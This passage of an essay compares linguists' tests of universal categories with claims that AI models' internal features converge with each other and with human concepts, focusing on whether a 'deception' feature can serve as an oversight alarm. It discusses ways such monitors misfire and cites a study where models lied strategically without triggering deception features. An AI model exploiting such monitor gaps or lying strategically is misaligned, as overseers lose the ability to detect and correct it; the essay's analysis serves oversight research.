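# What linguists' tests for universal categories imply for claims that AI and human concepts converge

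## Two claims about what AI systems learn

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained AI models. They have found that models from different developers contain similar internal features, which are units or directions that respond to the same things in the input. Linguists faced a comparable finding decades earlier in semantic typology, the study of how languages group things, events and relations under words. Some groupings recur across many languages, and linguists have had to work out how much of the similarity comes from the world, how much from the speakers and how much from the linguists' own methods. Their tests matter for AI because some developers now use internal features for oversight, checking and correcting what an AI system does by reading what happens inside it.

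Suppose an overseer finds a feature labelled "deception" in a language model, and it becomes active when a text is about somebody hiding the truth. She then finds a similar feature in models from four other developers. She reasons that five models are very unlikely to have learned the same thing by accident, so the feature must represent deception and she can use it as an alarm. This use is only slightly ahead of current practice. Anthropic tried out such features as tools when it assessed the alignment of its model Claude Opus 4.6, and its system card of April 2026 has a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations during training.

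Her reasoning treats two claims as one. The first, cross-model agreement, is that different models have similar features. The second, human match, is that a feature applies to the same cases as the human category it is named after. Four invented cases are enough to show that one claim can be true when the other is false.

| Case | Do people call it deception? | Feature in the first model | Similar features in the other four |
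|---|---|---|---|
| A seller hides crash damage from a car's buyer | Yes | Active | Active |
| A clinic keeps its patients' records confidential | No | Active | Active |
| A fund manager misleads clients using only true statements | Yes | Inactive | Inactive |
| A cook explains how to make onion soup | No | Inactive | Inactive |

The five models agree with one another on all four cases but with people on only two, the number expected by chance. The feature they share looks more like concealment than deception. The alarm would go off in the clinic case but not in the fund manager case, and finding the same feature in a sixth model would not correct these errors.

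The clinic example is plausible. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists the features that its researchers identified as related to deception, and the ten most frequent include "secrets/confidentiality", "data privacy" and "negation", although "related to deception" is a looser claim than "is deception". The fund manager example has a counterpart too. In the game that researchers built for *The Secret Agenda* (2025), automatically labelled deception features seldom became active when models lied strategically.

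If each of the five features applied to exactly the cases that people call deception, the five would agree with one another. Disagreement between models is therefore evidence that at least some of the features don't match the human concept, but agreement doesn't settle whether they match it.

Image recognition supplies a measured case of the same split, although it concerns errors and not features. Researchers there use a score called error consistency,

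$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share to expect by chance from how accurate each of them is. For *Beyond accuracy* (2020), researchers compared sixteen standard image networks with human observers. In all three experiments the networks agreed with each other even more than the humans agreed with other humans. A companion result appeared in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020): networks trained with human labels and networks trained without them failed on the same images, and neither kind failed where people did.

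*LAION-C* (2025) found that more recent vision models reached a consistency with humans of between 0.15 and 0.45, and concluded that the differences were still quite large. That seems a little harsh, because the theoretical maximum of 1 is clearly the wrong target. Humans in one of the 2020 experiments reached only 0.32 with each other, although the images differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

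Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect human and machine concepts to differ even where they look alike. One example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a 2017 OpenAI network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They propose writing its concept as sentiment$_M$, with an M for machine, as a reminder that it overlaps with human sentiment but probably differs from it systematically. They assume this difference, so it can't serve as evidence here. The notation is still useful because it leaves open whether the machine concept matches the human one until someone tests it.

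### What semantic typologists compare

*Semantic typology* (Moore, Donelson and colleagues, 2015) introduces the field by comparing how two languages describe a bee going into a house. An English speaker says that the bee flew into the house. A speaker of Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, might use the verb *óok*, which linguists gloss as "enter" but which more literally means "become inside". The Yucatec sentence does not mention flying, and it would also be true if somebody placed a toy house over a motionless bee. English speakers would not say that this second bee had flown into or entered the house. The two languages also divide the objects differently. The Yucatec noun for the bee is *kàab*, which the linguists gloss as "honey", and it is used with a counting word for living things. English has separate words for the insect and the food.

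A *category* is a set of cases that a word, a person or a model groups as one kind. For *óok*, these are events in which something comes to be inside something else. The *extension* of the word is all the cases it applies to, including the flying bee and the covered bee. The *focus* is the best example, which for *óok* might be a person walking in through a door, though we would have to ask speakers to be sure. The *boundary* is the region where cases stop belonging, such as when the toy house is halfway down over the bee.

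English *enter* and Yucatec *óok* could easily have the same focus. A linguist who showed speakers only people walking through doors would then report a perfect match between the two words, because the difference shows up only in odd cases like the covered bee. The overseer is in much the same position. She has seen her feature respond to clear cases of deception, but those cases are the least useful for telling whether it tracks deception or concealment.

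Dictionaries rarely record such details, so typologists mostly collect their own data. They show speakers of many languages the same drawings, video clips, objects or colour chips and ask for descriptions. In a 2008 study, for instance, Asifa Majid and colleagues played clips of cutting and breaking to speakers of 28 languages and compared which clips speakers of each language described with the same verb. A well-designed set of clips is based on an etic grid, a classification of the possible cases that does not depend on any one language. Typologists look for generalizations such as "most languages have a word for this" or "a language with a word for this also has a word for that". Moore and colleagues warn that the clips reveal a word's meaning only as projected onto the grid, which is not the same as the full range of things the word applies to.

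### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, turns each token into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Here $x$ is a token's list at one layer, and $D$ is the length of that list. A *feature* is a direction or unit in these activations that responds to some property of the input. A *concept* is the representation a person or model uses to sort cases into a category, and researchers hope that features will turn out to be concepts.

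The simplest way to look for a feature is a *linear probe*, a classifier that researchers fit on activations. They collect texts that they have marked as honest or deceptive, run them through the model, and adjust a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ until

$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the deceptive texts and near 0 for the honest ones. Here $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe starts from a human category, so it can show that the model's activations carry information about deception as the researchers marked it. It can't show that the model itself sorts cases that way.

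A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts from the other end. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary, and nobody tells it which entries to learn. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard form. An encoder first turns the activations into a list $z$ of length $M$, where $M$ can be much larger than $D$:

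$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the constants $b$ come out of training. TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative entry to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from what is left:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

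Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2$. An older version has no TopK and instead adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ for large entries, which also pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of $z$ is one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in the model's activations. The SAE in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) has 32,768 features, of which up to 32 can be active at once. This design assumes that a body of text involves many concepts but any single passage involves few.

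Claims about what models learn by themselves tend to rest on SAEs because an SAE provides a list of candidate features that no researcher specified in advance. SAEs are not better detectors than probes, however. On 113 yes-or-no tasks that Peng and colleagues review, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier using SAE features did not outperform one using the raw activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a similar comparison for deception in the model Gemma-2-27B, where the SAE gave no clear gain except for some probes in one setting.

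The features on the list have no names at first. To name one, researchers collect texts on which it is most active and texts on which its value is low, give both sets to a language model, and ask what the high-scoring texts have in common. One feature was most active on passages about Constantinople and the Eastern Roman Empire, some of them in French and Spanish, and got the label "Byzantine Empire". To check a label, researchers can have a language model mark whether the concept is present in further texts, then measure how well the marks fit the feature's values. But the label is based on the texts where the feature is most active, close to its focus, and may give little information about its boundary.

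To identify "similar" features in two models, researchers run the same texts through both and pair the features whose activity rises and falls together. They can't meaningfully compare the features' directions, because the two models' lists of activations have different lengths and no common axes. Pairing works for only a minority of features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that even two identically trained SAEs can learn different features.

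Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoided the problem by training one dictionary for four language models from different families, each with its own encoder and decoder. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations, against 83.1% for a separate SAE per model. The activity of its features was 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as that of features from separate SAEs matched afterwards, and feature descriptions carried over from one model to another. The training pushes the models towards agreement, because it rewards rebuilding one model's activations from another's code. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scores may come directly from this pressure. But the agreement largely remained when they let each model choose its active features independently.

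*One Adapter Pair per Model* puts a shared SAE on top of a common interface between models. When any two of the original models received the same input, their active features had an overlap of about 0.6 (features active in both divided by features active in either). Each model had 32 active features, so about 24 were shared. The overlap was equally high for a model that wasn't used to train the SAE. This is good evidence that the models agree with each other, but neither comparison includes human judgements about where a category ends, so neither is evidence for or against a match with human categories.

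### Three measures of similarity

Many claims about convergence concern how a model arranges all its inputs, meaning which ones it places near each other, rather than single features. To compare two models, researchers run the same $n$ inputs through both and stack the activations into two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines the three most common scores for this comparison.

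Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which began in neuroscience, measures how dissimilar each pair of inputs is within each model, collects the results in $D_X$ and $D_Y$, and correlates their rank orders:

$$\text{RSA} = \rho_S\big(\text{vec}(D_X), \text{vec}(D_Y)\big),$$

where vec lists each pair once and $\rho_S$ is Spearman's rank correlation. *Two models score high when they order pairs of inputs alike, from most similar to least.*

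Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting the average activation from each row, which gives $X_c$ and $Y_c$. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X_c^\top Y_c \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^\top X_c \rVert_F \, \lVert Y_c^\top Y_c \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *Two models score high when pairs of inputs that point the same way in one also do so in the other, counting how strongly.*

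Mutual nearest neighbours asks for less. For each input $i$, take the set $N_X(i)$ of the $k$ inputs closest to it in one model and the set $N_Y(i)$ in the other:

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Two models score high when inputs tend to have the same nearest neighbours in both. With $k = 10$, a score of 0.3 means that, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

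These scores can disagree about the same pair of models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that stretching all the distances in a model unevenly, while keeping their order, leaves every set of neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA. RSA would not change either, if it used those distances. The claim that "the models converge" is therefore incomplete without saying which score rose. Raw scores can also be inflated, especially for wide and deep models. Because RSA needs only a table of dissimilarities, human similarity judgements could replace one of the two models. Even a perfect result would not show where people stop using a word, because they can find the same scenes alike and still stop at different points, as speakers of English and Yucatec do.

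### Three views and five questions

If the agreement between models is real, one explanation is that shared concepts reflect the world. This view underlies the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Languages would share categories for a similar reason, because things come in groups before anybody names them. Agreement between models would then be real evidence that their concepts match human ones, since people live in the same world.

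Another view explains the agreement by shared pressures. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence among models to similar training data, scale and objectives. For languages, the pressures would be similar bodies, similar senses and the need to be understood with few words. On this view, models' concepts match human ones only to the extent that models and people face the same pressures.

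The remaining view is that the analyst produces much of the agreement. Critics of Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 study of colour words, the best-known work in semantic typology, argued that its standard chart of colour chips imposed the researchers' own categories on other languages. Hewitt and colleagues warn of a related bias in AI research, where people want to find human-like concepts in networks. If researchers apply the same kind of SAE and the same labelling procedure to every model, these shared methods may produce some of the similarity they find.

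All three views could be partly right. Applying the linguists' tests to models also relies on an analogy between words and features. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a feature has no community of speakers who correct one another, only the model and the SAE that a researcher trained on it. The views differ on five questions.

1. Are languages, or models, independent cases? Five models that learned from much the same text may be closer to one witness than to five.
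2. Does elicitation, the procedure by which a researcher gets a speaker or a model to reveal its categories, create the categories it finds? The view that blames the analyst depends on a yes.
3. How much agreement would turn up by chance, or because the measurement is too coarse to detect a difference?
4. Do the boundaries match as well as the focus, and whose categories are the standard? "Human" has to mean the speakers of some language, and English and Yucatec already disagree about a bee.
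5. How close must the match be for oversight? A feature that is right about the car seller and wrong about the fund manager may be good enough for sorting documents and useless as an alarm.

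## Shared concepts as a reflection of the world

If shared concepts reflect the world, anyone who looks closely enough should sort things into the same groups. Colour seemed an unpromising test of this, because the spectrum is continuous and anthropologists in the 1950s taught that each language divides it arbitrarily. According to Nautilus' *Why Red Means Red in Almost Every Language*, Paul Kay therefore expected trouble with the colour words when he went to Tahiti as a graduate student in 1959, but he had very little. One Tahitian word, *ninamu*, covered both green and blue, but most of the others matched categories he already knew, such as red, yellow, black and white. A few years later he compared notes with Brent Berlin, who had found the same categories among speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, including a single word for green and blue.

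### Twenty languages, then 110

For *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Berlin and Kay tested speakers of 20 languages and took the colour vocabularies of 78 more from earlier work. They counted only basic colour terms, of which English has eleven. Hardin, in *Berlin and Kay Theory*, explains that a basic term applies to many kinds of object (unlike *blonde*), isn't a compound (unlike *light blue*), and is one that most speakers use reliably (unlike *chartreuse*).

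Kay and Cook describe the procedure in *World Color Survey*. The researchers first asked each speaker, with no colours in sight, for the smallest set of simple words that could name any colour. Then they showed the speaker a chart of 329 colour chips, most of them in a grid of 40 hues at eight levels of lightness. For each word, the speaker marked all the chips it could apply to, which are the word's extension. The speaker also picked the best example, which is its focus.

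Berlin and Kay concluded that all the languages seemed to take their basic color terms from the same eleven categories: black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. Languages also seemed to acquire the terms in a partly fixed order: black and white first, then red, then green and yellow in either order, then blue, then brown, and finally the remaining four in any order. Someone who knew only that a language had six basic terms could therefore predict what they were.

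The order needed revision because the words in a language with only two colour words are broader than English "black" and "white". One covers white, red and yellow, and the other covers black, green and blue. Later versions therefore describe a new word as splitting a large category, and they allow the splits to happen in different orders. Some languages are still surprising. Karajá, spoken in Brazil, has four basic colour terms, and one of them covers yellow, green and blue.

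Anthropologists immediately objected to the sample. It was small, and 17 of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies, which might have grown alike through trade and contact. For most of them the researchers had tested a single speaker, in the San Francisco Bay area, and every speaker also knew English. It would hardly be surprising if people who lived in California and spoke English had something like the English colour categories. (Critics also attacked the chart itself, which is a separate matter.)

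Berlin, Kay and others replied with the World Color Survey, begun in 1976. Linguist-missionaries collected data from speakers of 110 unwritten languages in 45 families, with an average of 24 speakers per language. They were instructed to find people who spoke only one language where possible. They showed each speaker 330 color chips one at a time, in a fixed random order, and asked for a short name for each. They then showed the full chart and asked for the best examples of each name. The survey met most of the objections to the earlier sample, but for a long time nobody had an objective way to test whether the categories in the new data clustered. Researchers judged the charts by eye, which is unreliable because people readily see clusters in random dots.

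### The rotation test

Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, supplied the missing test. They reduced each colour word to a point. For each speaker they took the average position of all the chips that the speaker had called by that word, then averaged over speakers and moved the result to the most similar chip. They measured positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space whose distances are meant to correspond to how different two colours look. To measure how scattered the points were, they took each word $c$ in each language $l$, found the nearest word $c^*$ in every other language $l^*$, and added up the distances:

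$$D = \sum_{l,\,l^*}\;\sum_{c \in l}\;\min_{c^* \in l^*}\text{distance}(c, c^*).$$

A low $D$ means that words from different languages lie close together. To judge whether $D$ was low, Kay and Regier compared it with the values obtained after rotating each language's whole set of points around the hue circle by a random amount. This preserved the internal structure of each language and removed only its relation to other languages. Scattering the points at random would have been an unfairly easy comparison, because any sensible set of colour words is spread out over the colours, and two such sets will roughly match wherever they lie.

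Suppose one language has three colour words centred at 30°, 150° and 270° on the hue circle, and another has three at 40°, 160° and 280°. Each of the six words is 10° from its nearest counterpart, so $D$ is 60. Random rotations would give 180 on average, but one in six would give 60 or less because both languages space their words evenly. Two languages therefore provide very little evidence, and it takes many to rule out chance.

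Kay and Regier created 1,000 rotated versions of the survey. The real data had a lower $D$ than any of them ($P < 0.001$). They then measured the distance from the survey's words to those of the original 20 languages, and again the distance was smaller for the real data than for any rotated version. This result held when they removed the three unwritten languages from the older sample, so it didn't depend on comparing unwritten languages with each other.

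The points also gathered around the centres of the English colour terms. When each speaker's average is counted separately, the eleven chips at those centres had a mean of 153.3 points each, while the other 319 chips had a mean of 61.4. Another peak fell between English green and English blue, where the centre of a word covering both would be.

This is strong evidence that colour naming isn't arbitrary, and it answers the worry about industrialized languages rather well. But it is evidence about the centres of colour categories. A word for a narrow range of colours and a word for a broad one can have the same average position, and Kay and Regier accept that boundaries vary significantly between languages. They found that colour words, taken as a statistical aggregate across the world's languages, tend to centre on certain points in colour space.

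### In the world or in the eye?

Shared concepts could come from the things people look at or from the way people see, and there is evidence from colour for both. Anna Franklin and colleagues, whose work Nautilus reports, tested babies who had not yet learned any words. Babies who had seen a lime green swatch tended to look longer at a sea blue one than at a forest green one, as if only the blue belonged to a new category. Some colour boundaries thus seem to exist before language. Hardin describes evidence for the influence of the world, a model by Sergej Yendrikhovskij that grouped the colours in 630 natural images. The model used no colour words, yet the location, number and order of its groups were consistent with Berlin and Kay's eleven categories. Hardin points out that such explanations needn't exclude each other, and the same is true of a third kind, in which colour vocabularies divide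 up colour space efficiently.

It matters a lot for AI systems whether a shared concept reflects the world or human perception. The distinction makes little practical difference for people, since they share both the world and the same kind of eyes. If red is a category that exists in the world independently of human vision, there is reason to expect any system that learns about the world to find it. If red is a product of the human retina, the only reason to expect a model to find it is that the model learns from text and pictures made by and for people.

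Colour is also only one small area of meaning. Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard have proposed a set of *semantic primes*, meanings that cannot be defined in simpler terms and that they expect every language to be able to express. Examples include "I", "this", "good", "say" and "because". In *Lexico-semantic universals* (2001), Goddard used a diverse range of languages to check about 100 meanings that linguists, anthropologists and psychologists had proposed as universal. He looked for absolute and precise universals, and tentatively concluded that the primes were much stronger candidates than words for natural phenomena, body parts or concrete objects.

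The simplest version of the view has trouble explaining why "because" is a better candidate for a universal concept than "tree", since trees, like the sun and ears, seem to come ready grouped. Part of the reason may be how strict Goddard's standard is. A word whose most typical example is an ordinary tree still fails if it also covers shrubs or timber, whereas the colour test would have counted it as a near match. An overseer who needs to know exactly which cases count as "deception" needs a standard closer to Goddard's than to Kay and Regier's.

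### Natural abstractions

In AI safety, the best-developed version of the idea is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction here is a short summary of a complicated thing that keeps the information relevant to things far away from it. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but you only need its angle of rotation to predict how the rest of the gearbox will move. Wentworth is interested in abstractions because of alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, not the states of atoms, so an AI system needs some understanding of the same objects to do what people want. He divides the hypothesis into three sub-claims.

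- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
- *Human compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds and machines learn and use approximately the same summaries.

He also proposed a different kind of experiment for each sub-claim. The test of abstractability is to simulate a realistic system and check whether only a small amount of information reaches its distant parts. The test of human compatibility is to check whether that information corresponds to anything people recognize. The test of convergence is to train models in an environment whose abstractions are already known and look for those abstractions inside the models. Testing the sub-claims separately is useful because experiments could confirm two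 of them and show the third to be false.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, formalized part of this idea. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the predictions with some hidden variable, or *latent*, such as the temperature of a gas. Bob's latent, whatever it is, must contain Alice's latent $\Lambda$ if $\Lambda$ meets two conditions, which together make it a *natural latent*.

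- *Mediation*: once you know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ gives you no further information about $X_2$.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium at least approximately meets both conditions. You can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, studying the molecules in one chunk gives you no further information about those in a distant one.

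Wentworth and Lorell also use the colour of a bicycle to illustrate redundancy, and extending their example slightly shows how much the guarantee establishes. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be photographs of two patches of paint on the same bicycle, each with its own random scratches. Suppose brands A and B paint all their bicycles red and brand C paints all of its bicycles blue. Alice sorts bicycles by colour. Colour is a natural latent because either patch reveals it and, given the colour, the scratches on one patch give no information about the other. Bob sorts by brand. Brand also mediates, since it fixes the colour, but it isn't redundant, because a red patch could come from A or B. Alice's category can always be computed from Bob's, but not the other way round.

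The proof for the exact case is short. Alice can compute her latent from either part, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Given Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Both equal $\Lambda$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. $\Lambda$ is therefore constant given Bob's latent, which means Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, if Alice's latent is guaranteed to be computable from any mediating latent Bob might use, it must be computable from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, because each trivially mediates and Bob could use either one.

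Real cases meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell show that small departures weaken its conclusion only slightly. In one example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again with the same coin. The two results nearly always agree, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left over. The theorem therefore guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

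This result gives the view a condition it had lacked, under which translation between two sets of concepts must succeed. But it may not apply to the concepts an overseer cares about, because natural latents don't always exist. In the case of the fund manager who misleads clients using only true statements, if the parts of the world are the sentences of his letter, no single sentence reveals that the letter is misleading, so redundancy fails. Deception may be natural under some other way of dividing up the situation, but somebody would have to find it. Even then, a model could contain everything needed to identify deception without having a deception feature. Bob's latent likewise determines the colour of every bicycle, but nothing in his head need correspond to "red". He has "A" and "B", and would have to combine them.

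Wentworth and Lorell believe that concepts converge in practice, both between people and AI and among AI systems. They make a good argument about people, which is that babies learn a new word from a few examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. For people and AI, they point to how much of the structure in neural networks people can interpret, and cite work with sparse autoencoders. That evidence is weaker, because researchers typically name such features by looking at the texts on which they are most active.

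### From curve detectors to Plato

Interpretability researchers have proposed a similar idea. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made the speculative claim, called *universality*, that similar features and circuits form across neural networks and tasks. A circuit is a group of features and the connections between them. The researchers had found units that respond to curves in four image networks with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). All four also had units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which seem to help find the edges of objects. Nobody had asked for or expected such a detector, so finding it in all four networks is stronger evidence for universality than finding another "dog" unit would have been.

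Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and said it covered only a couple of low-level features. They also described how it could mislead. A fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector would respond together on most photographs, although they represent importantly different features. A fur coat or a hairless dog would activate only one of them, but a researcher who only correlates activity over ordinary pictures might never show the networks either one. This is the same problem of concealment and deception, but it is much easier to test here.

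In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured how similarly models arrange whole sets of inputs, rather than giving anecdotes about single features. They used a mutual nearest-neighbour score to compare 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and objective. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks arranged pictures similarly, while weak models differed from one another and from the strong ones. More surprisingly, models trained only on images agreed somewhat with models trained only on text. To test this, the researchers gave pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then checked whether pictures with similar neighbours had captions with similar neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

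Their explanation is that pictures and text are both projections of one underlying reality, and that models recover more of it as they grow. They give three reasons why larger models would converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that do more have less room to differ. If there is a best representation, large models are more likely to reach it than small ones. And although a large model could fit its data in countless ways, neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

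They also worked out an idealized case. A model that learns to tell which observations occur close together can end up with a similarity score, called pointwise mutual information, that depends only on how often they do:

$$K(x_a, x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}.$$

This is high when seeing $x_b$ makes $x_a$ much more likely than usual. If each event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one text, the frequencies are the same for pictures and texts, so a vision model and a language model must learn the same similarities. Real captions clearly don't meet this condition, because they leave out most of what is in a picture. Fuller captions should therefore bring better agreement between the models, and in a preliminary test they did. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that some content has no counterpart in the other medium, such as the sentence "I believe in the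 freedom of speech", which no photograph conveys.

The effect is small enough to call for some caution. Agreement between vision and language models rose with scale but reached only 0.16, or about one shared neighbour in six. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets a later re-test as suggesting that part of the reported alignment may be spurious.

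Later work has found stronger signs of shared structure. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review an experiment that matched a vision model to a language model using only the internal arrangement of each, with no paired examples. The matching was up to 100% accurate in a small test with ten classes. A more scalable version correctly classified 51.1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, compared with 10% for guessing. The two arrangements must have something in common for the matching to work this well.

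### Which claim the evidence supports

Wentworth's three sub-claims provide a way to sort this material. The comparison with linguistics is an argument by analogy, because none of the linguists set out to test his hypothesis.

| Evidence | Who or what the researchers compared | Sub-claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Colour words in 110 languages | People with people | Convergence, among humans only |
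| Semantic primes | Languages with languages | Convergence, among humans only |
| Colours in 630 natural images | Image statistics with colour categories | Abstractability and human compatibility, for colour |
| Curve detectors in four networks | Models with models | Convergence |
| 78 vision models; vision with language models | Models with models | Convergence |

The AI findings in the table all concern convergence, and none tests human compatibility. The colour survey doesn't test it either, because it compares people only with other people.

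The most valuable evidence for this view comes from direct comparisons between people and machines. In one, Huh and colleagues built a map of colours from how often colour words occur together in text, and another from how often colours occur together in CIFAR-10 images. Both maps roughly matched CIELAB, the colour space based on human perception that Kay and Regier used for their test. A much larger comparison, which Ramidi and Scharp also review, used 4.7 million judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out. The judgements covered 1,854 objects and came from people, a text-only language model and a model that also handles images. The maps of the objects computed from the models' judgements aligned strongly with the map computed from people's judgements.

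These results support human compatibility for colours and ordinary objects, but they concern how similar things are, not where a category ends. The odd-one-out study also relied on answers the models gave, as a person would, and these do not establish that a feature inside the models applies to the right cases. Brain recordings could offer another kind of comparison with humans, but *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention them only briefly, as additional support for the hypothesis.

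It is also unclear how far such a match reflects the world, because people shaped both sides of the comparison. Writers who see with human eyes produced the text, and engineers designed digital cameras to record colour in a way that suits human eyes. *An Ontology of Representations* generalises the objection, arguing that AI systems are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories. Ramidi and Scharp accept that a shared structure exists but reject the Platonic conclusion, since the structure might come from the algorithms, human brains or the conditions of life on Earth.

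If models learn human concepts because they learn from human data, an overseer can still read those concepts as long as the conditions stay the same. A concept that follows from the structure of the world should survive a change in how developers train models, whereas one that follows from shared training may not. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post of May 2026, argues that most of the existing evidence can't show which explanation is right, because learners under similar pressures would converge either way.

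## Shared concepts as a result of shared pressures

Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes, although sharks are fish and dolphins descend from land mammals. Both catch prey by swimming fast, and few shapes work well for that. Biologists call this convergent evolution. But the shape also depends on a backbone, which both inherited from a common ancestor. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they look very different.

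The *convergent abstraction hypothesis* applies this reasoning to concepts. It holds that learners arrive at the same concepts when they have similar data, goals and limits, and that their agreement depends on those conditions. Some of the conditions are very common. Describing every atom in an apple would take something like $10^{25}$ numbers, so almost any learner with limited memory has reason to treat the apple as one object with a position and a speed. Other conditions are much less common. Visiting aliens would probably have a concept of solid objects, but they would have to study people to acquire one of money or promises. Language models learn from what people write, so it would not be surprising if they had such concepts too.

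Linguists have studied such conditions for longer, because they have to explain both why languages agree and why they differ.

### Simple words and useful words

People everywhere have the same kinds of relatives, but languages group them differently. English uses *uncle* for a mother's brother and a father's brother, while many other languages have separate words for them. Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, proposed that all kinship vocabularies balance two general pressures, to be simple so that people can remember them and to be informative so that a listener can tell who the speaker means.

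The researchers tested the idea on kinship terms from 487 languages. According to Science News' *Family labels framed similarly across cultures*, they judged simplicity by the length of the definitions and informativeness by how well the words specify the intended relative. A word for "mother's brother or son's wife" would need a fairly long definition and would still leave the listener guessing between two people with little in common.

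Kemp and Regier considered 56 relatives, which can be grouped into about $10^{55}$ possible kinship systems. Levinson (2012) explained in a commentary on their work that real systems are a tiny fraction of these. The real systems come close to the best possible balance between simplicity and informativeness. Languages also tend to group distant relatives together, as English does with *cousin*, which makes sense if people seldom need to be exact about them.

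This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the idea that categories reflect the world, because biological relations are the same everywhere but kinship categories vary between languages. It is equally hard to reconcile with the view that languages can group relatives in any way.

### The information bottleneck

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, expressed the same trade-off in terms of information theory. A speaker has a meaning in mind and chooses a word, and a listener uses the word to work out what the speaker is thinking of. An efficient language minimizes

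$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U).$$

- $U$ is the set of things the speaker might be talking about, such as colour chips.
- $M$ is the set of meanings. Each meaning is a probability distribution over $U$, because the speaker is slightly unsure which exact shade she saw.
- $W$ is the set of words.
- $I(M;W)$ is the language's complexity, the number of bits of information that a word carries about the speaker's meaning.
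- $I(W;U)$ is its informativeness, the number of bits that a word gives the listener about the thing itself.
- $\beta$ sets how much complexity a bit of informativeness is worth.

The letter $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For words $W$ and things $U$, $I(W;U) = H(U) - H(U \mid W)$, where $H$ is uncertainty in bits.

Suppose there are only four shades, all equally common: light green, dark green, light blue and dark blue. When the speaker sees one, she gives it a probability of 75% and gives the remaining 25% to the other shade of the same hue, so she never confuses green with blue. Here are four languages she could speak.

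| Words in the language | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Total at β = 2 | Total at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Green" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
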